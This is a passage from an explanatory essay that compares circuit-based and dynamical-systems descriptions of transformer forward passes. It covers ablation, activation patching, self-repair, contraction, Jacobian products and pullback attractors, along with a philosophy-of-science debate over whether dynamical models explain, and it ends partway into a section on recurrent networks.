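# What dynamical vocabulary explains about transformers that attention-head and MLP circuits miss

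## Two descriptions of a transformer's forward pass

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a language model, it outputs a score for every token that might come next. It computes these scores in one sweep through a stack of layers, called the forward pass. Most work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, describes the forward pass as a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. A growing line of work describes it as a dynamical system, in which a state changes step by step and the layers serve as the time steps.

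One reason to compare the two descriptions comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, completes a sentence that says Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The researchers found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads that normally do little of this copying did it instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger effect for the same three heads, a change of 0.28 from a starting margin of 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the eight known backup heads along with the original three did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone.

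In circuit terms, GPT-2 small has a main set of name-copying heads and a spare set. In dynamical terms, removing the main heads pushed the model's internal state off its usual path, and later layers brought it most of the way back. Both descriptions fit the numbers, but it is less clear whether the dynamical one explains anything that the circuit one leaves out, particularly where many layers each make a small part of the correction and no single head stands out as the spare.

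### From tokens to scores

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every later part of the model adds its output.

Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. For a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, uses those weights to mix what it reads from their residual streams, and adds the result to the given token's residual stream. The MLP adds its result in the same way. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer work in parallel and that their outputs add up, which justifies treating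 each head, like each MLP, as a separate component.

The model normalises the residual stream before each component reads it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which removes its length but keeps its direction, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by a matrix called the unembedding, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

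Everything between the first vector and the last normalisation fits in one line:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream before layer l, and f_l(h(l)) is the sum of what that layer's heads and MLP add. The layer adds this update to the existing vector, so the final vector is the initial one plus the outputs of all the components. The subscript on f indicates that each layer of an ordinary transformer computes its update with its own weights.

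Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the update to one token's vector also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula doesn't show. One can let h stand for all the vectors together, or follow a single token and treat the others as an external input. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) defines a "controlled" recurrence at each token position, using control theory's term for a system with an external input.

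### The circuit description

The circuit description treats the residual stream as a sum of component outputs, so any component's output can depend on that of any earlier component, even with many layers in between. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe this as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge between two nodes wherever the output of one can contribute to the other. A circuit is a sparse part of this graph that is causally responsible for some behaviour. The models in their study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. Researchers also draw finer graphs, whose nodes are individual neurons or features (directions in the model's internal space that carry a meaning).

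The standard small example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. Its function is to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Take the input "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

1. A head in the earlier layer looks one token back from every position. At "sat" it reads "cat" and adds that information to the residual stream of "sat", which now carries a record of the token before it.
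2. A head in the later layer, working at the second "cat", searches for positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "sat", copies it, and raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

The second head depends on the first, so one-layer models have no induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, devised a test for induction heads that applies to models of any size. They ran models on repeated sequences of random tokens, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and also raised that token's logit. Only the repetition makes one continuation of random text more likely than another, so the test separates the mechanism from ordinary knowledge of which words go together.

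To find a circuit in a larger model, researchers intervene on its components. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they overwrite a component's output and measure how much worse the model performs. They can replace the output with zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over many texts (mean ablation) or its output on some other text (resample ablation). Zeros are a poor choice if later components rely on the average value as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, so they used mean ablation.

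Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the components' outputs, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Components that register only that the text is English, or that it states a fact, have the same output in both runs, so patching them does not change the answer. Putting outputs from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the swap to chosen connections and so shows which component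 feeds which.

A component can also matter in two ways, and the two call for different measurements. With the final normalisation factor held fixed, the logit of a token is a linear function of the last residual vector, and so it splits into one contribution per component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's contribution to the logit of the correct token its direct effect:

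direct effect of component i = W[correct token] · C_i

C_i is the component's output, and W[correct token] is the row of the unembedding for that token, adjusted for normalisation. The first head of an induction circuit may have almost no direct effect, since its output is useful only to the second head. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes any resulting changes in later components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a component can also break whatever depended on it. Rushing and Nanda give the illustrative case of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits whose removal lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2. They attribute the missing 0.3 to self-repair, a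 change in later components that offsets part of the loss.

With these tools, Wang and colleagues traced the "Mary and John" task to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. With every other head ablated, the 26 retained 87% of the full model's margin between the two names. This is strong evidence that the circuit can do the task, but weaker evidence that it is the whole mechanism. The team also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the remaining margins. The margins stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but differed by up to 3.09 logits, against an original margin of 3.56, when the team searched for the sets that would make them differ most.

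This method can miss backup heads. If either of two heads is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that such behaviour "does not fit well into our attempts of defining a circuit". The coarseness of heads and MLP blocks causes a separate problem. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks using two methods. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the overlap between circuits consisted of MLP blocks that the tasks share. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

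### The dynamical description

The dynamical description treats the same equation as a rule for how a state changes from layer to layer. The state is the residual stream, and the layer map is the function h + f_l(h), which takes the state before a layer to the state after it. The trajectory is the sequence of states from the first layer to the last. This idea predates its use on language models. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) traces it to work from 2017 and 2018 that treated deep networks as differential equations cut into discrete steps, one per layer.

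The vocabulary of stability comes from systems that settle. A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever someone lets it go, and a nudge on the way down does not change where it ends. The bottom is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it are its basin. A map on single numbers does the same, and it can have the form of the residual update:

x → x + (1 − x/2)

Starting from 10, repeated application gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2. Starting from −6, it gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5, also approaching 2. The number 2 is the attractor, and the whole number line is its basin. The two sequences begin 16 apart and are 1 apart after four steps. This shrinking of the distance between states is contraction. In dynamical terms, error correction is contraction, because an error is a displacement from the state the system would otherwise have been in.

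In the strict sense, an attractor is a set of states to which nearby states converge when the same map is applied repeatedly. An ordinary transformer does not meet this condition because each layer applies a different map. Papers on transformers often use "attractor" and related terms more loosely. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers of Meta's 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), the "attracting basins" are regions around the states that a model reaches on real text. These states withstand disturbance better than random states of the same length.

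The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, can be used to measure contraction without assuming an attractor. If the state before a layer shifts by a small amount d, the state after the layer shifts by approximately J·d, where J is that layer's Jacobian. In the numerical example, J is 1/2, so every difference is halved. In Llama 3.1 8B, the state has 4,096 entries, so J is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and it can shrink a disturbance in one direction while stretching or rotating it in another. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives their combined effect on a small disturbance.

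A disturbance can also lose its influence without getting smaller. Residual vectors tend to grow longer with depth, and normalisation divides out that length before each component receives them. A disturbance of constant size therefore makes up a shrinking share of what components receive. This dilution can look like error correction in an experiment that measures only the output, even though no layer has reduced the disturbance.

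For the induction head, the dynamical description would follow the vector at the second "cat" from layer to layer. At the second head's layer, that vector moves in a direction that the unembedding converts into a higher logit for "sat". The circuit diagram identifies the head that produced the movement and the earlier head it depended on. The trajectory and its Jacobians show how large the movement was and what would have happened to a slightly different vector arriving at the same layer.

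### What is in dispute

Nobody disputes the equation. Researchers disagree about which quantities in it explain a model's behaviour.

One side holds that circuits break up a process that spans many layers. Fernando and Guitchounts argued in 2025 that existing methods had yielded "only fragmentary insights". They drew a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers moved from looking for the meaning of single neurons to studying how the activity of whole populations changes. Their later paper, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), grants that circuit analysis and related methods are good at identifying what individual components represent, but argues that they leave open how later layers amplify, compress or redirect a disturbance. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) makes a related criticism without relying on attractors. It argues that most analyses inspect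 layers one or two at a time, and so cannot isolate computation that several layers perform only in combination.

The other side holds that the components are the explanation and the trajectory is their by-product. Elhage and colleagues considered treating the residual stream as something the layers refine step by step, but decided that it "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". Because the stream is a sum, they preferred to multiply out the weights and see how each part of the sum connects to the output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) similarly attribute compensation for a missing component to particular neurons and other small units whose fixed response to an upstream signal is already present in the intact model. If such accounts cover the known cases, saying that a state "returned to its basin" only renames what those units did. This objection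 is strongest when the model does not apply the same map repeatedly, because the theorems that make "attractor" a predictive term in physics then no longer apply automatically. To answer it, a dynamical account has to predict the result of some intervention that a list of components and connections would not have predicted.

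## What attractor and stability mean when every layer is a different map

The standard theorems about attractors require an autonomous system, meaning one in which the same rule acts at every step. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) explains that an autonomous system depends only on how much time has passed since the start, while a non-autonomous system also depends on the starting time. An ordinary transformer is non-autonomous. Layers 3 to 12 and layers 13 to 22 each apply ten steps, but they transform the same vector differently. The maps applied to a single token also change from prompt to prompt because they depend on the other tokens.

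Transformers also have a finite number of layers, while a strict attractor is defined in the limit of infinitely many steps. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the depth of transformers at between 6 and about 100 layers and concludes that attractors and other long-run concepts need finite-time versions.

Theorists can use "attractor" and "stability" in their strict senses if they simplify the model. In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025) proved that every token's vector shrinks to zero under some conditions on the attention weights and grows without bound under others. Their proofs assume that the weights stay constant over time, that time is unlimited, and that the model has no MLPs or normalisation. They also found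 that the convergent case hurts performance, which makes sense because a state that every input reaches carries no information about the input. If a language model does correct errors by convergence, it has to remove the errors while preserving the differences between prompts.

### Contraction without a fixed point

A layer leaves a state unchanged only if its update at that state is zero. The next layer has other weights and will usually move the same state. Two states can still converge. Suppose odd-numbered layers move a number x halfway to 0, and even-numbered layers move it halfway to 1:

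odd layers: x → x/2

even layers: x → (x + 1)/2

| After layer | Starting from 0 | Starting from 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

The odd layers leave only 0 in place and the even layers leave only 1 in place, so no point is fixed by every layer. Both sequences keep moving, but each layer halves the gap between them, so after four layers the starting point has only one-sixteenth of its original influence.

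If the alternation continued forever, every starting state would approach the same pattern, 1/3 after each odd layer and 2/3 after each even one. Huynh and Kalkan (2022), in *Pullback and forward attractors of contractive difference equations*, prove a general version. Suppose that, for some number T, any T successive maps together shrink all distances by at least a fixed factor. Then, under mild conditions that keep the states from growing without limit, exactly one trajectory stays bounded over the whole past and future, and all others converge to it. Individual maps may expand distances as long as every run of T maps contracts them. The attractor is this bounded trajectory, so it can change from layer to layer, and it repeats if the maps repeat.

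Evidence of an attractor has to come from two states that start apart and end closer together. Small updates in late layers are not evidence of one. If every layer's update were zero, every state would be a fixed point, and a disturbance of any size would reach the last layer intact.

### Stable layers in an unstable stack

For a repeated map, the usual test of stability uses the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose line it preserves. If all of them are smaller than 1 in size, repeated application shrinks every small disturbance to nothing. The test fails when the matrix changes from layer to layer. Take

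J1 = [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]]

and its transpose,

J2 = [[0.5, 0], [4, 0.5]].

Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so a stack built from either one alone would be stable. But their product is

J1 · J2 = [[16.25, 2], [2, 0.25]],

which has an eigenvalue near 16.5. A disturbance of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 4) after the layer with J2 and (16.25, 2) after the layer with J1. J2 turns the first coordinate into four times as much of the second, and J1 does the reverse, so each layer amplifies what the other has produced. When J1 repeats, nothing feeds the second coordinate, and the growth dies out.

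Even under J1 alone, a disturbance of (0, 1) takes six layers to fall below its original size. Its length is about 4 after each of the first two layers, then 3, 2 and 1.25. The eigenvalues correctly imply that the disturbance disappears in the long run, but a finite stack can end while it is still larger than it started. A stack of three such layers would triple it.

Judging each layer separately can also make a stable sequence look unstable. A layer that doubles the first coordinate and cuts the second to a tenth is unstable by itself, and so is a layer that cuts the first to a tenth and doubles the second. Applied one after the other, they shrink every disturbance to a fifth of its length.

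A safe layer-by-layer test uses the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which a matrix lengthens any vector. If this factor is below 1 in every layer, the stack contracts. For J1 and J2 it is about 4.06. *Polytope Lyapunov functions for stable and for stabilizable LSS* (2014) gives the exact condition for disturbances to die out whatever order the matrices are applied in. The joint spectral radius, the largest average growth per step over ever longer products, must be below 1. Here it is also 4.06. A trained transformer applies a finite number of layers in one fixed order, so a researcher can skip these worst-case limits and multiply the model's actual Jacobians.

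### One distance for all layers

To say that two states came closer, one must compare a distance at one layer with a distance at another. This is less innocent than it sounds. Write F_l(h) for the layer map h + f_l(h), and suppose that every F_l is invertible, so that each state after a layer comes from exactly one state before it. Then one can relabel the state before layer l by the initial state that led to it:

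y(l) = (F_(l−1) ∘ … ∘ F_0)⁻¹(h(l))

In these coordinates y(l+1) = y(l), so every trajectory stays at one point. In the halving example, 0.625 after layer 4 has the label 0 and 1.125 has the label 8, so the gap is 8 at every layer. If we instead measure the original states with a unit of length that shrinks to a quarter of its size at each layer, the contraction becomes an expansion, and the gap grows from 8 to 16, 32, 64 and 128. Someone who can choose new coordinates at each layer can therefore report convergence, divergence or rest for the same computation. The only exception is when a layer sends two different states to the same state, because no relabelling can separate them again.

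The skip connection, the term h(l) that each layer carries over unchanged into its output, removes most of this freedom. A layer produces "old state plus update" only if the old and new states use the same coordinates. If each layer had its own change of coordinates, the first term would become a matrix times the old state, and the equation would no longer have that form. We can still apply a single change of coordinates to all layers. This could be a rotation, which preserves lengths, or a stretching, which changes them, so the architecture provides a shared space but doesn't determine how much each direction in it should count.

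Measurements partly support treating the space as shared. Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual entries of the residual stream show strong continuity from layer to layer. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* cites earlier work in which the states of adjacent layers matched almost perfectly after a linear map. That result is weaker evidence for a shared space, because the fitted map may itself be a change of coordinates.

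The skip connection's influence also varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the skip connection's contribution, the identity matrix, from each layer's Jacobian. The size of the remainder relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.963 in early layers to 0.518 in late ones. In the early layers, then, the response to a small disturbance comes mostly from the heads and the MLP, and the skip connection does little to preserve the disturbance.

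Measuring disturbances by their effect on the final output lets researchers compare disturbances injected at different layers, but it can't show one disturbance fading along the way. Once a disturbance is present and the rest of the pass is fixed, its effect on the output is the same number at every layer it passes through. This measure therefore has the same limitation as the standing-still coordinate system, except that it is defined from the output. To show fading, researchers need a distance inside the residual stream, usually the ordinary length of the difference vector or the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states.

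### Dilution, contraction and cancellation

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 5 to a residual stream of length 10, and the output has nearly returned to normal by the last layer. Three processes could explain this.

A disturbance can be diluted without the model responding to it. If the residual stream's length grows from 10 to 100 while the disturbance's length stays at 5, the disturbance falls from 50% of the stream's length to 5%. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream lengthens whenever the updates point partly along it, and reports lengths up to 120 times those in its proposed modified design. The same growth weakens later layers, because their updates also become a smaller fraction of the stream.

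Contraction shortens the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed states, say from 5 to 0.5. In active cancellation, particular later components respond to the disturbance by adding a vector that points against it.

A frozen run isolates dilution from the components' responses to the disturbance. The researcher runs the model undisturbed and saves every component's output, then adds the disturbance and holds all later components at their saved outputs. Because the stream is a sum, the difference between the two runs stays at exactly 5 through the last layer, and only its share of the stream falls. If the later components are instead allowed to respond, any departure from the frozen run is due to them. The values below assume that the stream's final length stays near 100 in all three cases.

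| Process | Length of the difference | Share of the stream | Change along the original disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution alone | 5 → 5 | 50% → 5% | 0 |
| Contraction, direction kept | 5 → 0.5 | 50% → 0.5% | −4.5 |
| Cancellation with side effects | 5 → 6.3 | 50% → 6.3% | −3 |

In the last row, one component removes 3 of the 5 units of the original difference, but others respond by adding a new difference of 6 units at right angles to it. The model ends up further from its undisturbed state even though it has cancelled much of the original difference.

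Contraction and cancellation are related through the skip connection. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes out the length of a small disturbance d after a residual update. With J_f for the Jacobian of the update alone, it is

‖d + J_f·d‖² = ‖d‖² + ‖J_f·d‖² + 2 d·(J_f·d)

The middle term is never negative, so the disturbance can shrink only if the last term is negative and larger in size. This requires the change in the update to point partly against the disturbance. Contraction in ordinary distance therefore always involves cancellation by something in the layer. The word "contraction" describes the net result but doesn't identify the components that produced it. To find them, one can compare each component's output in the disturbed and undisturbed runs, measure how far the change points against the disturbance, and then freeze that component alone to see whether the disturbance survives. Calling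 a region contracting also requires testing disturbances in many directions, since a single head may cancel a disturbance in one direction and leave those in other directions unchanged.

Normalisation does not do this by itself. *Chaos in reason* notes that it removes from each component's input the part of a disturbance that only lengthens or shortens the state, while the skip connection carries that part forward. The components therefore cannot respond to it. For the other directions, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) says that normalisation weakens a disturbance of fixed size more when the residual stream vector is longer, but the next weight matrix may amplify it again. The paper leaves it as an empirical question whether the product of these factors usually grows or shrinks in trained models.

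An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows how much depends on the choice of measurement. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a concept vector to the tokens of one sentence in a prompt and compared the resulting residual stream with the normal one. Dilution could explain why the angle between the two returned towards zero over later layers, but not why the difference along the injected direction also shrank in absolute terms, roughly exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively attenuates disturbances. The measurement supports cancellation along that one direction but does not establish contraction, because the difference could have moved into other directions.

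Other results in the same paper indicate that some of it did. After an injection at layer 2 into one of five sentences, all 32 heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most strongly towards that sentence. Converting the final token's residual stream into logits identified the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, against 20% by chance. The injection's effect on another token therefore grew while the original displacement faded. Tracking only the injected direction would have shown a recovery and missed the model's use of the disturbance.

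In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, artificial states with the same mean and covariance as real ones became shorter at many layers, while real states generally grew longer. A layer adds its output to the state, so it can shorten the state only if that output points partly against it, and a random vector in thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular. This is a different sign that updates can subtract from a state as well as dilute it. It doesn't show contraction, though, because that requires comparing the distance between two states. The paper also examines distances, by moving a state along a circle and measuring how fast the output moves, but it focuses on regions where the output moves slowly compared with their surroundings, and these regions can still stretch distances somewhat.

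### Substitutes for the strict terms

The most direct substitute for an attractor is finite-depth contraction, which means that between two specified layers, the distance between any two states in a specified set shrinks by at least a specified factor, under a chosen distance measure. In the halving example, layers 1 to 4 reduce every distance by a factor of 16. Results for consecutive runs of layers can be combined to make predictions. If one run shrinks differences to a quarter and the next at most doubles them, any disturbance in the tested region should be at most half its original size after both runs. Later layers may still expand the differences that earlier ones shrank.

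Under this definition, a basin depends on the chosen tolerance. In the halving example, if final states within 1 of each other count as the same, starting states up to 16 apart belong to the same basin. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 1.6. A finite stack has a clear border between basins only where its layers greatly increase the distance between states on opposite sides.

Products of Jacobians give a more detailed picture, with a factor for each direction. Farid uses a standard summary, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which for K layers is

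Λ = (1/K) · log σ_max(J_K ⋯ J_1)

where σ_max is the largest singular value. A negative value means that the run of layers shrinks every small disturbance. For the four halving layers, Λ is −log 2, or about −0.69. Applied to the whole product, the formula avoids the mistake of judging a stack by its separate layers. The difference matters in practice: in two small Pythia models, Farid found that training greatly increased the stretching by individual layers and much less that of the whole stack, because successive layers came to stretch different directions.

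A Jacobian is accurate only for small changes near one trajectory, and removing an attention head may not be a small change. A simple test of whether the linear approximation holds is to double the disturbance and check whether its effect doubles. The choice of state also matters, because if the state is a single token's vector, information that attention has moved to other tokens looks lost. Farid avoids this by treating the vectors of all 16 tokens in a context as one state.

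Summaries that ignore overall size can't show whether distances shrink. One example is effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the response. Fernando and Guitchounts report that the product of Llama's Jacobians has an effective rank of 6.7 out of 4,096. This shows that the response narrows to a few directions, but the figure would be the same if the stack enlarged every disturbance a thousandfold.

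Because normalisation divides out the length of the state, some researchers study only whether directions converge. Directions can converge without any contraction. For example, if each layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, four layers take (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (16, 1) and (16, −1). The distance between them is still 2, but the angle has fallen from 90 degrees to about 7 because the first coordinate, which they share, has grown while the second has not.

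Theorists can prove that directions converge even when the maps never repeat. *Random Quadratic Form on a Sphere* (Engel and Shalova, 2026) studies a toy transformer without attention, whose layers have fresh random weights at every moment and keep each token's vector at length 1. A single token wanders over the sphere with no preferred direction, but almost any two tokens subject to the same random weights end up pointing the same way or exactly opposite ways. The attractor is a pair of opposite points that keeps moving. It exists even though the layers don't share a map, which answers part of the objection to dynamical language. But the result holds for infinite time, and it treats opposite directions as equivalent, although they would produce very different logits.

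Trained weights need not behave like random ones. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) cites work on random attention weights that identifies conditions under which tokens cluster less. Farid measured how closely the tokens of a prompt agree in direction in GPT-2, on a scale where 1 means they all point the same way. With random weights, the value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the idealised theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 over all twelve layers. This measurement compares different tokens in one prompt, so it does not test whether a disturbed token returns to its own normal direction.

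The pullback attractor is the closest formal counterpart of the attractor when the rules change with time. *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) distinguishes two ways to extend the concept to such rules. One treats time as part of the state and looks for a uniform attractor, a fixed set that attracts everything whatever the starting time. In the halving example, this set consists of the points 1/3 and 2/3. The other way, which gives the pullback attractor, lets the attracting set change with time. To find it for a transformer, one would fix a layer, start from earlier and earlier layers, and ask what set the states at the fixed layer approach. If the alternating halving layers had no beginning, that set would be the single point 2/3 after every even layer.

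Huynh, Kloeden and Pötzsche (2022), in *Numerical Dynamics of Integrodifference Equations*, explain that a pullback attractor requires an infinite past, while a forward attractor, which describes where states go from now on, requires an infinite future. They also point out that systems with the same pullback attractor can behave differently afterwards. For example, if all layers before layer 0 halve the state and all layers from layer 0 on double it, the pullback attractor is 0 at every layer, because infinitely many halvings erase any starting value. But a disturbance introduced at layer 5 doubles at every later layer. Experiments on error correction introduce disturbances partway through the stack, so knowing the pullback attractor is not enough to predict whether later layers will correct them.

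Because a model has a first layer, applying the definition of a pullback attractor requires inventing earlier layers, and the result depends on which layers we invent. If we pick any initial state p and add an endless series of earlier layers that each move the state halfway to p, then the further back we start, the closer the state is to p when it reaches the model's first layer. The model's trajectory from p then becomes the pullback attractor. Since p was arbitrary, any trajectory of the model can be made a pullback attractor this way, even one that a tiny disturbance would disrupt.

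## When a dynamical description says more than a circuit

Researchers can measure how much consecutive layers shrink a disturbance without finding a strict attractor. A sceptic can accept these measurements but argue that they explain nothing, because the heads and MLPs already account for the shrinkage.

### The redescription objection

A transformer computes its output using only heads, MLPs, normalisation and the embedding and unembedding matrices, so for a given prompt their weights determine every state on the trajectory. If a disturbed state moves back towards its usual path, particular heads and neurons must have added vectors that pushed it there. Once a researcher has identified them, saying that the state "returned to its attractor" names the recovery but adds no further cause. The explanation is also circular if the only evidence for a basin is that states recover.

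The weights determine a transformer's trajectory, but they also determine which heads form a circuit. If that makes a dynamical description a mere redescription of the weights, then a circuit is one too. A list of eight billion weights is not an explanation, and both circuits and dynamical descriptions summarize the weights. Neither summary contains the other. For example, the 26 heads of the "Mary and John" circuit do not determine GPT-2 small's trajectory, because the rest of the model also writes to the residual stream.

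A stronger version of the objection is that the dynamical summary is unnecessary if the component summary already covers everything it does. Researchers can remove the parts of a circuit and check experimentally what each one does, but a basin is not a part, and no head or MLP takes "distance from the basin" as an input.

### A disputed case from motor control

Philosophers of science had much the same argument about models of the brain and behaviour, and one of their main test cases was finger coordination. People who wag both index fingers slowly can keep up either of two rhythms. In the in-phase rhythm, both fingers point inward and then outward together. In the anti-phase rhythm, they move in parallel like windscreen wipers. At high speed only the in-phase rhythm is stable, and people who began with the other one slip into it. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses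 the equation that Haken, Kelso and Bunz proposed for this in 1985:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0° for the in-phase rhythm and 180° for the anti-phase one. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster.

The right-hand side is zero at both rhythms, so either could continue indefinitely if nothing disturbed it. Their stability depends on what happens to small deviations. Near 0°, a deviation shrinks at the rate a + 4b, which is always positive. Near 180°, it shrinks at the rate 4b − a, which is positive only if b/a is above 0.25. Above that value, an unstable point where cos φ = −a/4b marks the border between the two basins. With a set to 1, the equation gives these values:

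| b/a | Recovery rate, in-phase | Recovery rate, anti-phase | Push needed to leave anti-phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 76° |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 34° |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 (deviations grow) | any |

The equation therefore implies more than the switch. As the fingers speed up, the anti-phase rhythm should recover more slowly from a push, and a smaller push should end it. Slowing down again should not bring the anti-phase rhythm back, because fingers that have reached the in-phase rhythm stay in its basin.

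Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that such a model only redescribes the behaviour unless its elements plausibly map onto the elements of a mechanism. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, spells out their requirement that the model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and that the mathematical dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. On this view, the finger model doesn't explain the movement, because the phase difference is a feature of the movement and not a part of the nervous system that produces it. The model's correct predictions don't make it explanatory, since a falling barometer also predicts a storm without explaining it.

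Zednik makes the complaint more specific. The equation works because moving fingers behave like coupled oscillators, but it doesn't show which other systems behave that way or when fingers would stop doing so. A description of the nerves and muscles probably would show both.

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, had already defended the opposite view. They hold that a model is a sufficient explanation if it describes what happens and correctly predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. They consider it an advantage that such a model leaves out the parts, because one equation can then describe physically different systems. In an experiment they describe, two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. Their movements synchronized when their eyes were open and drifted out of sync when they were closed.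 A dynamical model captured this with a single parameter for whether the eyes were open, without tracing the path from light to retina to muscle.

Ross replies directly to Kaplan and Craver. She thinks appeals to predictive success don't answer their objection, and relies instead on cases where different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Neurons with different ion channels can fire in qualitatively the same way, and a two-variable equation can reproduce the pattern they share. The equation explains why these different neurons fire alike by leaving out the details that make no difference, whereas a list of one neuron's channels explains only how that neuron fires. Gervais (2015) also concedes that prediction, support for what-if questions and unification are not enough, but argues that dynamical models without a mechanism still provide understanding. His claim is harder to test by experiment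 than Ross's.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen took a middle position in *Dynamic Mechanistic Explanation* (2010). According to the blog post *mechanisms and models of mechanisms* (2016), they argued that researchers should first find the real parts of a system by experiment, then use the results to model how those parts change over time. Their main example is circadian rhythms, the daily cycles in living things. A diagram of genes and proteins that inhibit one another does not show whether their levels will keep oscillating or settle down, so researchers have to solve the model's equations to find out.

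This middle position suits transformers well, because researchers already know the parts and the equations that connect them. The residual stream is an internal state that every component reads and writes, unlike the phase difference in the finger model, which is an outward feature of behaviour. A dynamical model that predicts the residual stream after layer 12 from the stream before that layer therefore easily meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Their objection is stronger against summaries of the stream that no component reads, such as a state's position on a two-dimensional plot or its distance from typical states. Those summaries need separate evidence that changing them changes what the transformer does.

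Chemero and Silberstein report two warning signs, identified by Bechtel, that explaining a system by its parts may not work: the parts do not perform distinct operations, or the behaviour results mainly from nonlinear interactions among them. Transformers show some of both. Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks shared many MLP blocks, and the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small back one another up. Neither result shows that decomposition has failed. Circuits of single neurons were more specific to their tasks, and researchers discovered the interaction among the heads because they knew which heads to remove.

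### What a shared map buys

Recurrent networks show what dynamical analysis can deliver when its formal requirements hold. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same map F at every step:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

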